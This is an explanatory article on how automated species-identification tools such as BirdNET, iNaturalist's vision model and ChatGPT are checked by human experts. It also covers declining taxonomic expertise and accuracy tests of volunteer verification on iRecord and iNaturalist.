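# Keeping enough human expertise to check automated classifiers: lessons from species identification

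## How species are identified and where a human check enters

Species identification means deciding which known species an organism belongs to, from the organism itself or from a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of its DNA. Ecologists, fisheries managers, plant-health inspectors and conservation groups all depend on it. For most of its history, it was a skill people developed over years of studying one group of organisms, but software now does much of it. In *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps*, Truong and Van der Wal (2024) found 206 natural-history apps that name species automatically, with an estimated 125 million downloads between them. The software makes mistakes, and somebody has to be able to notice them, which gets harder as the number of specialists falls for many groups of organisms. Verification capacity is the ability of the available people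 to detect a given kind of error without the automated tool.

Describing a species is different from identifying one. A taxonomist is a specialist who describes, names and classifies species and can reliably identify specimens of some group. To describe a new species, the taxonomist compares specimens, argues in print that some of them form a distinct kind, and names that kind. The name attaches formally to one preserved individual, the type specimen, which later workers can examine when they disagree about what the name covers. Identification is far more common and means assigning a specimen, image or recording to a species already described. Classifiers can only identify, so they cannot give a correct answer when the species in a picture has not been described.

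### How a specialist arrives at a name

Wäldchen, Rzanny and colleagues (2018) explain in *Automated plant species identification* that botanists work from characters, which are features they can count or measure, such as the number of petals, or describe in words, such as leaf shape. A diagnostic character separates a species from those it resembles. An identification key arranges such characters as a series of choices. At each step, the reader picks the statement that fits the specimen from two or more options (for example, leaves in opposite pairs or leaves arranged singly), and the choice leads to another step or to a name.

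Using a key takes judgement because individuals vary. Field scabious, a common grassland plant, has large undivided leaves at the ground and deeply lobed ones on the stem, so a single leaf can lead a beginner down the wrong branch of the key. Closely related species may differ only in a tiny feature, such as the position of the ovary in the flower, which often isn't visible in a photograph even when the flower is. Plants may also have no flowers for much of the year.

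The specialist checks the name that comes out of the key. One way is to compare the specimen with others that experts have already identified. Museums and herbaria keep voucher specimens for this, preserved so that anyone can test an identification again later. Another way is to compare the specimen's DNA with a barcode library, a database of short DNA sequences that each carry a species name. The specialist also considers range and season, because a name may fit what the specimen looks like and still be improbable for that country in that month.

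### What a classifier returns

A classifier is software that assigns an image, sound or DNA sequence to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train it on examples that people have already identified, and the program adjusts its internal parameters to separate the labelled species as well as possible. Engineers had to specify what older systems measured, such as the outline of a leaf, but current neural networks derive their own features from the pixels. For each new image, the network computes a score for every category and suggests those with the highest scores.

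The network can only choose from a fixed list of species, which causes problems when a plant is not on it. Ideally, the network would give every listed species a low score for such a plant. But Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this aim conflicts with tolerating variation within a species. A network flexible enough to recognize scabious leaves of every shape will also tend to match unlisted plants to species on the list.

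BirdNET, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology, identifies birds by sound. It converts a recording into spectrograms, which are pictures of pitch against time, and classifies those. BirdNET's *Models* gives 6,522 categories for version 2.4. According to Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding*, the program cuts the recording into three-second segments and gives each candidate species in each segment a confidence score between 0 and 1. It reports the species whose scores pass a threshold that the user sets. The user can also supply a place and a week of the year, and the program then considers only birds likely to occur there and then. (A developer preview of version 3.0, which BirdNET (2025) put out in November 2025, drops the fixed three-second window.)

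A classifier's confidence score can be read as the probability that its answer is right only after the score has been calibrated against checked examples. Symes and colleagues warn that BirdNET may identify some species correctly at a score of 0.25, while for others it is rarely right below 0.99.

iNaturalist is an online platform where people post photographs of wild organisms and identify one another's finds. Its vision model learns from those identifications. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) puts the January 2026 version at 112,613 taxa, mostly species, and a taxon gets in once it has about 100 photographs from 60 observations. A species that people seldom photograph therefore stays off the list. Plankton imagers are a third kind of system in routine use: they photograph particles in seawater, and their classifiers sort the pictures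 into groups that are often coarser than species.

A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT instead generates a species name as text, using associations it has learned between images and language, rather than choosing from a fixed list. A user can tell it which country the image is from, but Paez Salamanca (2026) notes in *Is conservation AI ready?* that nothing in such a model strictly rules out animals that do not live there.

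### Precision, recall and ground truth

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its answers with the ground truth, the identifications they treat as correct in training or testing. Despite the name, these are ordinary identifications made by people, and they contain errors.

Precision is the share of a classifier's reports of a species that are correct. Recall is the share of the species' real occurrences that the classifier reports. In *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of tropical wrens, researchers checked 1,350 BirdNET detections, 450 for each of three species. The table shows how that checked set changes as the threshold rises.

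| Score threshold | Detections kept | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Share of the 1,048 correct detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,350 | 1,048 | 302 | 77.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 682 | 68 | 90.9% | 65.1% |

The higher threshold removes 234 wrong detections and 366 correct ones. The last column is not yet recall, because the 1,350 detections don't include wren songs that BirdNET never reported. To measure recall, someone has to listen to whole recordings. If the listener hears 40 songs and BirdNET reported 30 of them, recall is 75%. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities*, a study in Nebraska, therefore used 60 random detections of each species to measure precision and a separate sample of 50 random two-minute recordings to measure recall.

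Whether recall or precision matters more depends on the consequences of an error. *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* (Ghani, Baier and colleagues, 2026) recommends favouring recall when a survey must not miss a rare species, and precision when each false alarm triggers an expensive response.

### Five points where people come in

A verifier is a person who judges whether an identification by someone else, or by software, is right. Human experts do more for a classifier than verify identifications, and their knowledge enters at five points.

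1. Labelling the training data. People name the photographs and recordings from which the classifier learns, and it learns their mistakes as well. Ghani and colleagues advise annotators to work from written rules and a shared scale of certainty, to label background noise and non-target species too, and to pass disagreements to experts who settle them.

2. Building the test set. Someone has to identify a separate body of material, preferably from places and times that played no part in training. Otherwise a network can score well by recognising the background noise of a site. Pérez-Granados, in *Optimizing BirdNET*, describes a set of this kind with more than 90,000 annotated vocalizations from over 1,100 bird species.

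3. Deciding doubtful cases. Under selective classification, a project accepts the classifier's answer above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Doubt can also come from other users. For a survey of Brazil's Atlantic Forest, *Integrating images, sounds, citizen science and AI to assess the biodiversity*, the researchers took iNaturalist's automatic suggestions, let other users propose changes, and then accepted or rejected each change themselves.

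4. Auditing routine output. A confident wrong answer never reaches the pile of doubtful cases. To find such answers, people must check a verification sample, a part of the output that they use to estimate the error rate of the whole, including answers nobody had reason to question.

5. Revising the categories. Taxonomists split species, merge them and rename them, and the classifier's list has to follow. iNaturalist retrains its model every month or two, partly for this reason. Corrections to old records can have the same effect: commenters on iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model (v2.3) including 1,624 new taxa* expected the next version to drop one moth in favour of its close relatives, after volunteers had reworked a batch of misidentified records.

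Some of these jobs need more expertise than others. A good amateur can label thousands of common garden birds, but deciding that one porcupine species is really several takes a taxonomist who knows porcupines.

### A Colombian opossum, step by step

In May 2026 camera traps in the Morrocoy reserves, remnants of dry forest in the Montes de María region of Colombia, photographed a small ground-living mammal. Sembrandopaz, which runs the reserves, had thousands of images to review and little taxonomic help, so it was using ChatGPT for preliminary identification. The prompt gave the country and described a triangular face, a long tail held level and possible banding. ChatGPT returned *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, the cacomistle, a relative of the raccoon whose known range runs from southern Mexico to Panama. Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto of EAFIT University confirmed that the animal was *Metachirus myosuros*,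 a four-eyed opossum, which is a marsupial (Kyoseva 2026, *New study maps where AI species identification fails*). The prompt may have made the error more likely, since cacomistles have long banded tails.

People must have labelled many of the animal pictures in ChatGPT's training data, but OpenAI does not disclose that data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it included any correctly labelled photographs of this opossum.

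After the event, Paez Salamanca built a test set of 10,000 iNaturalist photographs, 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. Every species had at least one Colombian record, but the photographs could come from anywhere. Within each group, the sampling program randomly selected one of three orders, then a genus, then a species, so that obscure genera counted as much as familiar ones. The sample included 1,690 of 2,771 eligible species. Paez Salamanca removed file names, dates and coordinates and submitted the images to GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the study appeared. Paez Salamanca told the model only that the animal was seen in Colombia and required it to name a family, genus and species, with no option to decline.

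GPT-5.2 named the right species for 948 of the 10,000 images, or 9.5%. It was right for 18.9% of reptile images and 17.2% of mammal images, but for under 5% in each of the other groups. Among mammals, the odds of a correct answer were about three times as high with each increase of one standard deviation in the (logarithmic) number of public photographs of a species, and roughly 70% lower with a similar shift toward recently described species. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini showed the same general pattern.

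The 9.5% figure needs careful interpretation. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reports that its specialist model averaged 90.7% accuracy in iNaturalist's own 2024 test. But that test drew observations at random, which favours species that people photograph often, while Paez Salamanca's design deliberately gave weight to less photographed species and required an answer even for hopeless pictures. Some of Paez Salamanca's fitted figures are also puzzling, so the raw counts look safer. One curve puts accuracy at 41% for mammals near the least photographed end of the range, which is hard to reconcile with 17.2% for mammals overall if accuracy rises with the number of photographs. The reference names came from agreement among iNaturalist users rather than from voucher specimens. The three mammal orders tested were primates, rodents and carnivores,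 so the test included no marsupials and does not directly measure GPT-5.2's accuracy on opossums.

The opossum was correctly named because a specialist reviewed it as a doubtful case. The model's stated confidence would have been little help in choosing which images to send for review, because in the 10,000-image test GPT-5.2 marked 83.6% of its answers as medium confidence and only 1.5% as high. Paez Salamanca would instead let the model leave an image unresolved, compare every proposed name with national checklists and known ranges, and refer rare, threatened, newly described or out-of-range records to an expert, together with the original image, the date, the habitat and some indication of size. A checklist would have caught the cacomistle error without an expert, but it would not have identified the animal as an opossum. A project that used the list as a rigid filter would also discard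 genuine discoveries outside a species' known range.

The article discusses three camera-trap records in detail but gives no error rate for the thousands of others, so the number of wrong names accepted as plausible is unknown. An audit to estimate it would have to include the images that raised no doubts.

Another of those three records, a porcupine, shows the need to revise categories. Zoologists had described its species, *Coendou vossi*, only in 2025, after revising a group of similar porcupines previously classified under an older name. ChatGPT gave a superseded name that public resources still use. A verifier with a slightly old field guide could well have accepted it.

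## How many people can still identify species

The broadest recent count of specialists covers only insects in Europe. The European Red List of Insect Taxonomists, published in 2022, rates the supply of experts much as the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates species' risk of extinction. The European Union commissioned the report, and the IUCN produced it with the scientific publisher Pensoft and CETAF, a consortium of natural history collections.

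### Europe's list of insect specialists

The team analysed thousands of taxonomic papers from the previous decade to see who was publishing and where. It also contacted more than fifty institutions and asked entomologists to identify themselves in an online survey. *European Red List of Insect Taxonomists* (Stoyanova, 2023) reports that 1,527 people in 44 countries responded, 1,196 of them in the EU. The team then used numerical criteria to assign a category to each of 29 insect orders, the large divisions such as beetles or flies. The categories range from Adequate Capacity, equivalent to the IUCN's Least Concern, to Eroded Capacity, equivalent to Extinct.

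By the figures in CETAF's *Who will save us?*, 12 of the 29 insect orders (41.4%) lack enough specialists, or 10 (34.5%) if only EU countries are counted. Each order counts equally, whether it has a handful of European species or many thousands, so these percentages are not shares of insect species.

The results for the four largest orders (beetles; flies; butterflies and moths; and wasps, bees, ants and sawflies) are probably more useful. More than 80% of countries had somebody working on them, but only a few had adequate capacity. Czechia, Germany and Russia ranked highest overall, while Ireland, Latvia and Malta were among those with too few taxonomists. A leaflet on the project, the European Commission's *European Red List of Insect Taxonomists*, adds that no country has full capacity across all insect groups. Expertise tends to be greater in richer countries, and it is scarcer in the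 countries with the most species.

The specialists are also getting older. According to a National Wildlife Federation article on the shortage of entomologists, the report found that the vast majority of taxonomists were over 40 and only 6% were at an early stage of their careers.

The Red List survey shows where specialists are scarce in Europe. Measuring how fast their number is changing would require repeating the survey, because the team has run it only once, with a method devised for the purpose. The decline mentioned in the Red List's publicity is therefore not something the survey measured. The survey also relied on people to describe themselves as taxonomists, which an amateur who can name every ground beetle in a county might not do.

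### Hungary and Britain

Löbl, Klausnitzer and colleagues (2023) report in *The Silent Extinction of Species and Taxonomists* that Hungary has 35,650 recorded animal species, excluding single-celled ones. The country has no expert for 15,250 of these (42.7%) and only one or two, often retired, for another 12,010 (33.7%). They conclude that Hungarian taxonomists can reliably identify only the remaining 8,410 species (23.6%).

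That conclusion is harsher than the numbers justify. One good specialist can still identify a group's specimens, as long as that person is alive and willing. For the middle third of the fauna, nobody else can give a second opinion or take over from that specialist. A Hungarian museum can also send a difficult specimen abroad. Löbl and colleagues received the figures as a personal communication, without a published method, so readers cannot tell who counted as an expert. Still, this tally comes closer than any other to measuring verification capacity, because it covers identification group by group.

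Löbl and colleagues cite figures for Britain in which the numbers of taxonomic publications and their authors have fallen steadily since the middle of the twentieth century. The House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology heard of similar trends in particular journals for its *Fifth Report* of 2008. In *The Lichenologist*, the share of articles that were British-based fell from over 90% to under 10% in fifty years. That share can fall simply because foreign authors submit more, so it is weaker evidence of decline than a falling number of authors.

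The committee found that nobody had comprehensively counted British taxonomists for more than ten years, but it got exact staff numbers from one employer, CAB International (CABI), which works on agricultural pests and diseases.

| CABI taxonomists working on | 1992 | 2002 | 2008 | 2011 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insects and arachnids | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fungi | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
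| Nematodes and parasites | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

One employer's staff list does not show how much expertise a whole country has, and the committee found large differences between groups of organisms. It found no shortage of people who could identify birds, butterflies and some families of flowering plants, mainly because of well-organised volunteers. For larger fungi, one witness put the number of British taxonomists at "the fingers of one hand or maybe less". Another witness knew of no taxonomic activity in the country on rotifers (microscopic freshwater animals) or springtails. A British project that runs BirdNET should therefore be able to find people who know the songs, but a project that classifies images of soil animals may not find anyone who can identify them.

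### The count that goes up

Other researchers have counted more taxonomists than ever. *The population ecology and social behaviour of taxonomists* (Joppa, Roberts and Pimm, 2011) defines taxonomists as the people who describe new species. Joppa and colleagues used databases for six groups (flowering plants, spiders, amphibians, birds, mammals and cone snails) to count how many different people had described a species in each five-year period. The numbers were rising roughly exponentially. The curves hardly changed when they counted only senior authors, which suggests that the growth is not just a result of papers now listing more junior collaborators.

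Costello, Wilson and Houlding (2013) estimated the number of taxonomists worldwide in *More Taxonomists Describing Significantly Fewer Species per Unit Effort*. One set of databases listed about 8,600 people who described 30,484 species between 2000 and 2009, and another study put the total named in that decade at 166,000. Scaling up in proportion gives 8,600 × 166,000 ÷ 30,484, or about 47,000 people. Costello and colleagues call this a minimum, because the databases shorten long author lists to "et al." and some taxonomists described nothing new in those years. The estimate could also be too high, because scaling counts people twice if they described species both inside and outside the sample.

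They also checked whether occasional authors were behind the growth. Between 38% and 44% of authors described only one species in a decade, and that share has shown no trend since 1900. They cite profiles from Europe, the UK and Canada in which most taxonomists are not close to retirement. This does not necessarily conflict with the Red List, because a 45-year-old is over 40 but may have twenty working years left.

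The number of taxonomists can be growing worldwide and still be falling in Britain, because much of the growth is outside the old centres of taxonomy. Costello and colleagues cite studies in which the ratio of animal taxonomists in South America and the Asia-Pacific region to those in Europe and North America grew 2.5-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. A list from the journal Zootaxa has 1,046 taxonomists in Brazil and 211 in the United Kingdom.

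In the first reply, *Still not enough taxonomists*, Bacher examined two very large groups of parasitic wasps that Joppa and colleagues had left out. The number of authors describing species in these groups was also increasing, but each author was describing about as many species as in 1940. Bacher inferred that the supply of undescribed wasps was not yet limiting the work. (Costello and colleagues later fitted longer trends to the same data and did find a decline per author.) In Bacher's view, taxonomists could grow in number and still be too few for the task. Joppa, Roberts and Pimm, in *Taxonomy that matters*, agreed that more were needed.

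de Carvalho, Ebach and colleagues (2014), in *Does counting species count as taxonomy?*, objected to the definition itself. They accept that more people are describing species, but think it irrelevant to the health of the field. To call all such people taxonomists is, they write, "akin to defining racing car drivers as those who own a car". They distinguish people with full-time, supported posts in taxonomy from "surviving taxonomists", who fit it around research in ecology or genetics. Full-time posts are disappearing in the UK, the US and Australia, according to de Carvalho and colleagues, who cite other papers for this and give no count of their own. Joppa and colleagues had already allowed for something similar: people who do nothing but taxonomy might be getting scarcer while the describing of species spread to others.

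### Authors, posts and people who can identify

Far more people may describe species than are paid to do so, as is the case for rove beetles, a very large family. Löbl and colleagues report that European taxonomists described 3,968 species of them from 2000 to 2014. Twenty-four people in paid posts described 519 of those species, and 44 unpaid taxonomists, either retired or amateur, described the rest. Europe therefore had 68 active rove-beetle taxonomists if the unpaid ones are counted, and 24 if they are not. An ecologist in Hungary could not learn from either figure whether anyone can name the beetles in a particular sample.

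Describing species and identifying them are related skills, but many people do only one. Someone who knows every hoverfly in Britain may never describe a new one, because so few remain undescribed. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their count of authors misses people like this. Conversely, a geneticist who helps to split one frog species into two is counted as an author, but may not be able to name the other frogs of the same country. Counts of posts can also mislead, because job titles stay the same while the work changes. A senior manager at the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, told the Lords committee that people who call themselves taxonomists now spend a smaller proportion of their time describing species.

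Bird and plant taxonomists have also become more specialized. Joppa and colleagues found that since about 1950 only a minority of them have described species in more than one family, even over a whole career. Amphibian taxonomists showed the opposite trend. The number of taxonomists can therefore rise while each covers less. Drew (2011), in *Are We Losing the Science of Taxonomy?*, describes the case of Harley Brown, a zoologist in Oklahoma. Museums all over the world had sent him riffle beetles, small beetles that live in streams, to identify. Brown died in 2008. When Michael Mares, a museum director there, wanted to return the collections, many of the people who had sent them had also died. Mares points out that even a beetle specialist may be unable to tell riffle beetles apart.

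To check a classifier, a project needs people who have the time and can identify the species of one group in one region, often from a photograph or a recording. None of these studies counted such people. For Europe's insects, the Red List and the Hungarian tally are better guides than the growth in the number of authors, which is weak evidence against them.

### Why the posts went, and when

An account in Times Higher Education dates the start of the decline in British entomology to the late 1950s and 1960s, when the generation then working seems to have left no successors. Löbl and colleagues give a similar date for taxonomy as a whole, writing that until about two generations ago many universities taught it and productive taxonomists could reach senior positions. By 2008, witnesses were telling the Lords committee that British universities had no lichen taxonomists left and effectively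 no specialists in fungal classification. Much of the teaching disappeared along with the posts. Museums employ many of the remaining taxonomists, but CETAF's director, Ana Casino, says museum staff probably meet too few students.

The way universities judge research made matters worse. The Journal Impact Factor, which Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher created in the 1960s to help select journals for a citation index, is the average number of citations a journal's papers receive in the two years after publication. Employers and funders later used it to judge individual scientists. Taxonomists do badly on it because their work is cited slowly and over a long period. In a spot check of several large monographs, the references were on average 61 years old. A thorough revision of a group also takes years and produces one publication. People who use species names seldom cite the descriptions behind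 them, and Wägele, Klussmann-Kolb and colleagues (2011), in *The taxonomist*, blame this habit for low recognition and reduced funding.

Grants for taxonomic projects in England and the United States have been falling since at least the 1990s, according to Löbl and colleagues. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme to train new taxonomists, but de Carvalho and colleagues point out that most of the academic jobs that should have followed never appeared. Short contracts also suit the work badly, because revising a large group can take longer than the contract lasts. Simon Leather, an ecologist whom Drew interviewed, describes a circle in which taxonomists win few grants, so they do not sit on the panels that award them, and universities avoid hiring people who bring in little money.

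Much of the money went to molecular biology. Lynn Kimsey, an entomologist at the University of California, Davis, told the National Wildlife Federation that almost all the funding from agencies such as the National Science Foundation goes to DNA work. Kimsey's department once had three insect and spider taxonomists, and Kimsey expected two to leave within five years without being replaced. DNA sequencing, rather than image recognition, therefore contributed to the decline by competing for funds.

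Volunteers have made up part of the loss. They run most biological recording in Britain, but they choose which species to record and prefer attractive ones. The Lords committee heard that a once-thriving volunteer community for freshwater diatoms, single-celled algae that indicate water quality, had almost disappeared as people retired or left. Among the recorders of one county natural history society, two were in their thirties and most were over fifty. As de Carvalho and colleagues observe, amateurs also have no professional duty to train anyone, so expertise in a group of species can disappear within a few years if it depends on them.

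### A shortage older than the software

CABI had lost all twelve of its insect and arachnid taxonomists by 2002. In 2014, *Automatic identification of species with neural networks* opened with the shortage of trained taxonomists and proposed image recognition as a way to relieve it. The shortage was therefore one reason for building classifiers, and most documented losses happened before the public had apps that could identify a plant or a bird.

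This limits what other fields can learn from species identification. The case shows what happens when automation arrives where experts are already scarce, but it gives no evidence that automation caused the scarcity. A field that adopts classifiers while it still has plenty of specialists won't necessarily follow the same path. The apps may have worsened the shortage since, for instance by giving employers an excuse to leave posts empty. The Red List cannot show whether they did, because it is a single measurement from a time when the apps were already common. Whether people lose skill by relying on such tools is a separate question, which other experiments have studied.

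Many taxonomists doubt that more technology will cure the shortage. In *The taxonomic impediment*, an editorial with a long list of signatories, Engel, Ceríaco and colleagues (2021) argue that the field lacks taxonomists, not technical approaches. The title is the usual name for the problem, and they point out that since 1994 it has meant both the inadequate resources for taxonomy and the resulting gap between the species that exist and those known to science.

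Löbl and colleagues describe a British expedition that collected insects in a national park on Sulawesi in 1985. The specimens have been in a museum ever since, and after 38 years specialists had identified only about a quarter of them. Access to the specimens was not an obstacle, and for most of that time neither was a lack of microscopes or identification keys.

The signatories are judging the value of their own profession, and the same names recur. Ivan Löbl also signed this editorial, and Alain Dubois signed both it and the reply to Costello and colleagues. Their argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A good classifier can do much of the routine naming of common birds, but it cannot independently check its own answers, and for that task the shortage of people matters as much as Engel and colleagues think.

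The title of Sun's (2026) *Thirty years after "The Naturalists Are Dying Off"* recalls a warning by the conservation biologist Reed Noss. Over those thirty years, conservation biology gained global databases, remote sensing and artificial intelligence, while field natural history and taxonomy lost visibility and support. Sun says the two trends coincided, but does not provide a new count of naturalists or test whether one trend caused the other. According to Sun, the remaining experts keep species identifications reliable, and their knowledge of particular organisms and places helps researchers evaluate predictive models. Sun thinks this matters most where climate change and invasive species are altering established ecological relationships.

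## Who checks automated identifications and how accurate the results are

Volunteers on websites now do much of the everyday checking of species identifications. In the United Kingdom, iRecord sends sightings to experts from the national recording schemes, each of which covers one group of organisms. On iNaturalist, any user can check any record, and the site accepts a name once enough users agree on it.

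Both systems also handle names that did not come from software. An iNaturalist observer may start from the vision model's suggestion, but experienced users also click on suggestions just to save typing, as two of them told iNaturalist (2024). The record doesn't show whether the person knew the species or accepted the model's suggestion without knowing it. Accuracy figures for the site therefore measure people and software together.

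### The experts behind iRecord

A record on iRecord consists of a species name, a place, a date and sometimes a photograph. It starts out unconfirmed. Automatic rules flag it if the place or season is unusual for the species, or if the species is hard to identify. A verifier from the recording scheme then reviews it. According to iRecord's *Verification and record checks*, nearly all verifiers are expert volunteers. Large schemes often have one for each county, a small scheme may have one or a few for the whole country, and some groups of species have none.

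If a photograph or specimen settles the identification, the verifier marks the record as correct or incorrect. Many records have neither. The verifier can still accept one of these as "considered correct" after weighing how hard the species is to identify, the date, the place and the recorder's experience. If the name is probably wrong, the verifier can reject the record as "unable to verify". A plausible record stays unconfirmed if there is too little evidence to rule out a mistake.

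An expert may therefore accept a record without seeing a picture of the organism, and sometimes no person checks the record at all. A few schemes were already letting the automatic rules mark uncontroversial records as considered correct, according to *Feedback from verification workshop* (2019) by the Biological Records Centre, which runs iRecord. Such rules save time, but a common beetle entered under the name of an equally common relative would pass them if both species live in the same county and are active in the same month.

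The workshop took up automation because the number of incoming records was "increasing beyond the capacity of the existing pool of verifiers". Six years later, Lowe, Pocock and Bowler examined the records still awaiting verification in August 2025 in *Supporting verification using new technologies*. Of these records, 85% were less than a year old, and 59% of those were less than a month old, so about half the backlog had arrived within the past month. In two online focus groups, verifiers generally called their workload manageable but also described growing pressure and schemes that rely on a few individuals.

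This is more reassuring than the 2019 warning, with some reservations. When many new records are arriving, most of a backlog can be recent even if nobody ever checks the old records. Lowe and colleagues also found that verifiers usually decide quickly, but they timed only the records that already had a decision. Their summary gives proportions rather than totals, so the number of records per verifier remains unclear.

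Fungi and lichens were an exception to the quick decisions. Many of their records waited more than ten years, until new verifiers joined who could judge them. That fits the evidence the House of Lords committee heard in 2008 that few people in Britain could identify larger fungi. The hoverfly records still waiting came from the Channel Islands, which the Hoverfly Recording Scheme doesn't cover.

Most verifiers in the focus groups start with records that have photographs, come from experienced recorders, or are of distinctive or common species. Many also approve records in batches, using their own criteria. Both habits clear many records quickly, but they leave records of difficult species from unknown recorders until last, and those records probably contain more errors.

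Lowe and colleagues propose software that would combine the photograph, recorder's experience, place and date to estimate how likely a record is to be correct. A language model would help write feedback to recorders. The verifiers liked the idea of software that flags and prioritises records, but wanted people to keep making the decisions. The proposal is at an early stage, and no trial has been reported. Better prioritisation would not settle the identification of species that only a microscope or genetic test can separate.

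### Agreement among users

iNaturalist doesn't appoint verifiers. Anyone can identify, and an expert's identification counts no more than a beginner's, as Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, explain. A record of a wild organism with a date, a place and a photograph or sound becomes "Research Grade" once it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species. (It can also qualify at a coarser level, such as genus, if users decide that nobody could take it further.) The observer's own identification counts as one of the two. An observer can accept the model's suggestion, one other user can agree, and the record is then Research Grade.

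The two-thirds rule makes a wrong name easier to challenge than to replace. If two users have agreed on the wrong species, one dissenter reduces their share to exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, and the record loses its grade. But if the first two never withdraw, five people must agree on the right name to establish it, because four out of six is also exactly two-thirds. Five people who know mallards are easy to find, but the whole site may not have five who know a particular springtail. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a user who works through disputed records describes calling in one identifier after another to pass the threshold, often because the original observer left years ago.

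Every week, iNaturalist exports its openly licensed Research Grade records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the international database where many researchers get their data. Callaghan and colleagues warn those researchers that the grade doesn't guarantee a correct name. They also report that the amount of data people contribute to iNaturalist has grown by an average of 50% a year over the past decade.

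The supply of identifiers has to keep up with that growth. Callaghan and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Campbell and colleagues which found that most identifiers are experienced, even though the site doesn't require experience. In December 2025 iNaturalist surveyed its most prolific identifiers, and nearly 2,500 people with at least 2,000 identifications each replied. According to the WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* (2026), respondents felt overwhelmed by the number of records, thought there were too few active identifiers, and complained about the time it takes to correct the vision model's suggestions. The survey left out occasional identifiers, so it doesn't show what share of the work prolific identifiers do.

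### Testing Research Grade

In January 2024 iNaturalist began measuring how often the names on its records are correct. For each experiment, staff drew records at random and asked users to check them. To validate a record, a user needed at least three "improving" identifications of that species or group, meaning the user was the first to propose a name that others then supported. The later rounds also required those identifications to come from the same part of the world.

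| Experiment | Records sampled | Validators matched by | Research Grade records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | Species or group | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | The same, within a continent | 97% |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | The same, within a continent | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | The same, within a country where possible | 95% |

In the first round, 887 of the 1,232 people contacted took part. They covered 96% of the sample, with an average of four validators per record. More than 2,750 people took part in the third round.

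The first sample included 534 Research Grade records, of which validators judged 13 wrong and 14 uncertain. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, eight of the wrong records had the name of a different organism, three had a more precise name than the photograph justified, and two combined photographs of different organisms. Scott Loarie, who ran the experiments, put the number of Research Grade records on the site at 107.7 million. If 13 in 534 is typical, about 2.6 million of them were wrong, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 13 errors.

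In the February round, 79% of the records still marked "Needs ID", which people couldn't check, were correct, compared with 97% of Research Grade records. A second opinion therefore seems to help, although part of the gap may arise because difficult records are less likely to get one.

Common, easily recognised species such as mallards and monarch butterflies raise the averages considerably. In the third experiment, Research Grade names were right only 81% of the time for European fungus species with at least 100 records on the site. The 95% interval was 68% to 91%, which corresponds to only about fifty checked records. For rare African insects, iNaturalist had a sample of five records after two rounds and an accuracy estimate of 60%, with an interval of 15% to 95%. Even after the fourth round, with 12,464 Research Grade records checked in all, the samples of rare species were too small for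 a confident estimate in any group, according to iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

iNaturalist (2026) mentions a newer round of the experiment in December 2025, and Callaghan and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which 1% of Research Grade records were wrong and 8% uncertain, compared with 2% and 3% in the first experiment. iNaturalist's earlier measure counted a record as accurate only if validators confirmed it, so by that measure accuracy has dropped to 91%, even though validators found fewer definite errors.

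Which of these changes matters more depends on why the validators were uncertain. A record counts as uncertain if the photograph is poor, if validators disagree, if they know the genus but not the local species, or if nobody qualified replies. Stricter matching of validators to places may have changed how common each of these reasons is. A large uncertain share is a problem in itself for anyone who wants to know whether names are right, because it includes the records that the available people could not check.

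### Were the validators good enough?

Many participants doubted the standard for qualifying. Some would have preferred specialists with credentials from outside the site, and three improving identifications is a lenient requirement. Identifications of a user's own photographs also counted if others agreed with them. Loarie conceded that someone who labelled a thousand unknown records "honey bee" might qualify by luck. *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)* describes a Tasmanian identifier who received plants and animals from all over Australia in the February 2026 round and couldn't usefully name most of them.

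iNaturalist answered that validators of the same record rarely contradicted each other: this happened for 1.6% of records in the first experiment and 1.2% in the second. That would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently, but they could see the existing name and one another's answers. Loarie argued that hiding these would matter only in a test of the validators' skill. This seems wrong. If people lean towards a name that is already there, some errors pass as correct and the accuracy figure comes out too high. One commenter pointed out that museum specialists also see earlier labels when they re-examine a specimen. That is a fair defence of the practice, but an experiment designed to estimate an error rate needs more independence than routine museum work.

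Another participant objected that the published figure would overstate the accuracy of records outside the sample. By this participant's estimate, sampled records receive three to five extra identifications, while an ordinary Research Grade record often has only two precise ones. The objection is weaker than it seems, because iNaturalist scores the name a record had when staff drew the sample, and extra scrutiny afterwards should expose more errors. One validator in the third experiment found what looked like the first Mexican record of a salamander, which earlier users had given another name. The correction improves that record, but millions of records outside the sample don't get this extra check.

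Dennis Paulson, a dragonfly specialist, thought the test was too easy. Most of the 13 dragonfly species that Paulson received in the fourth round were among the simplest to identify, mainly from the eastern United States, and Paulson suggested trying the tropics. In a separate check, iNaturalist used a model of where species live to pick out the 223 most geographically unusual dragonfly records, and Paulson found that 197 of them (88%) had wrong names. A fly specialist who did the same for hoverflies found 267 errors among 365 records (73%). These error rates don't contradict the 95% average, because they cover only the most unusual records on the site, but they show that one expert can find many errors when the records are well chosen.

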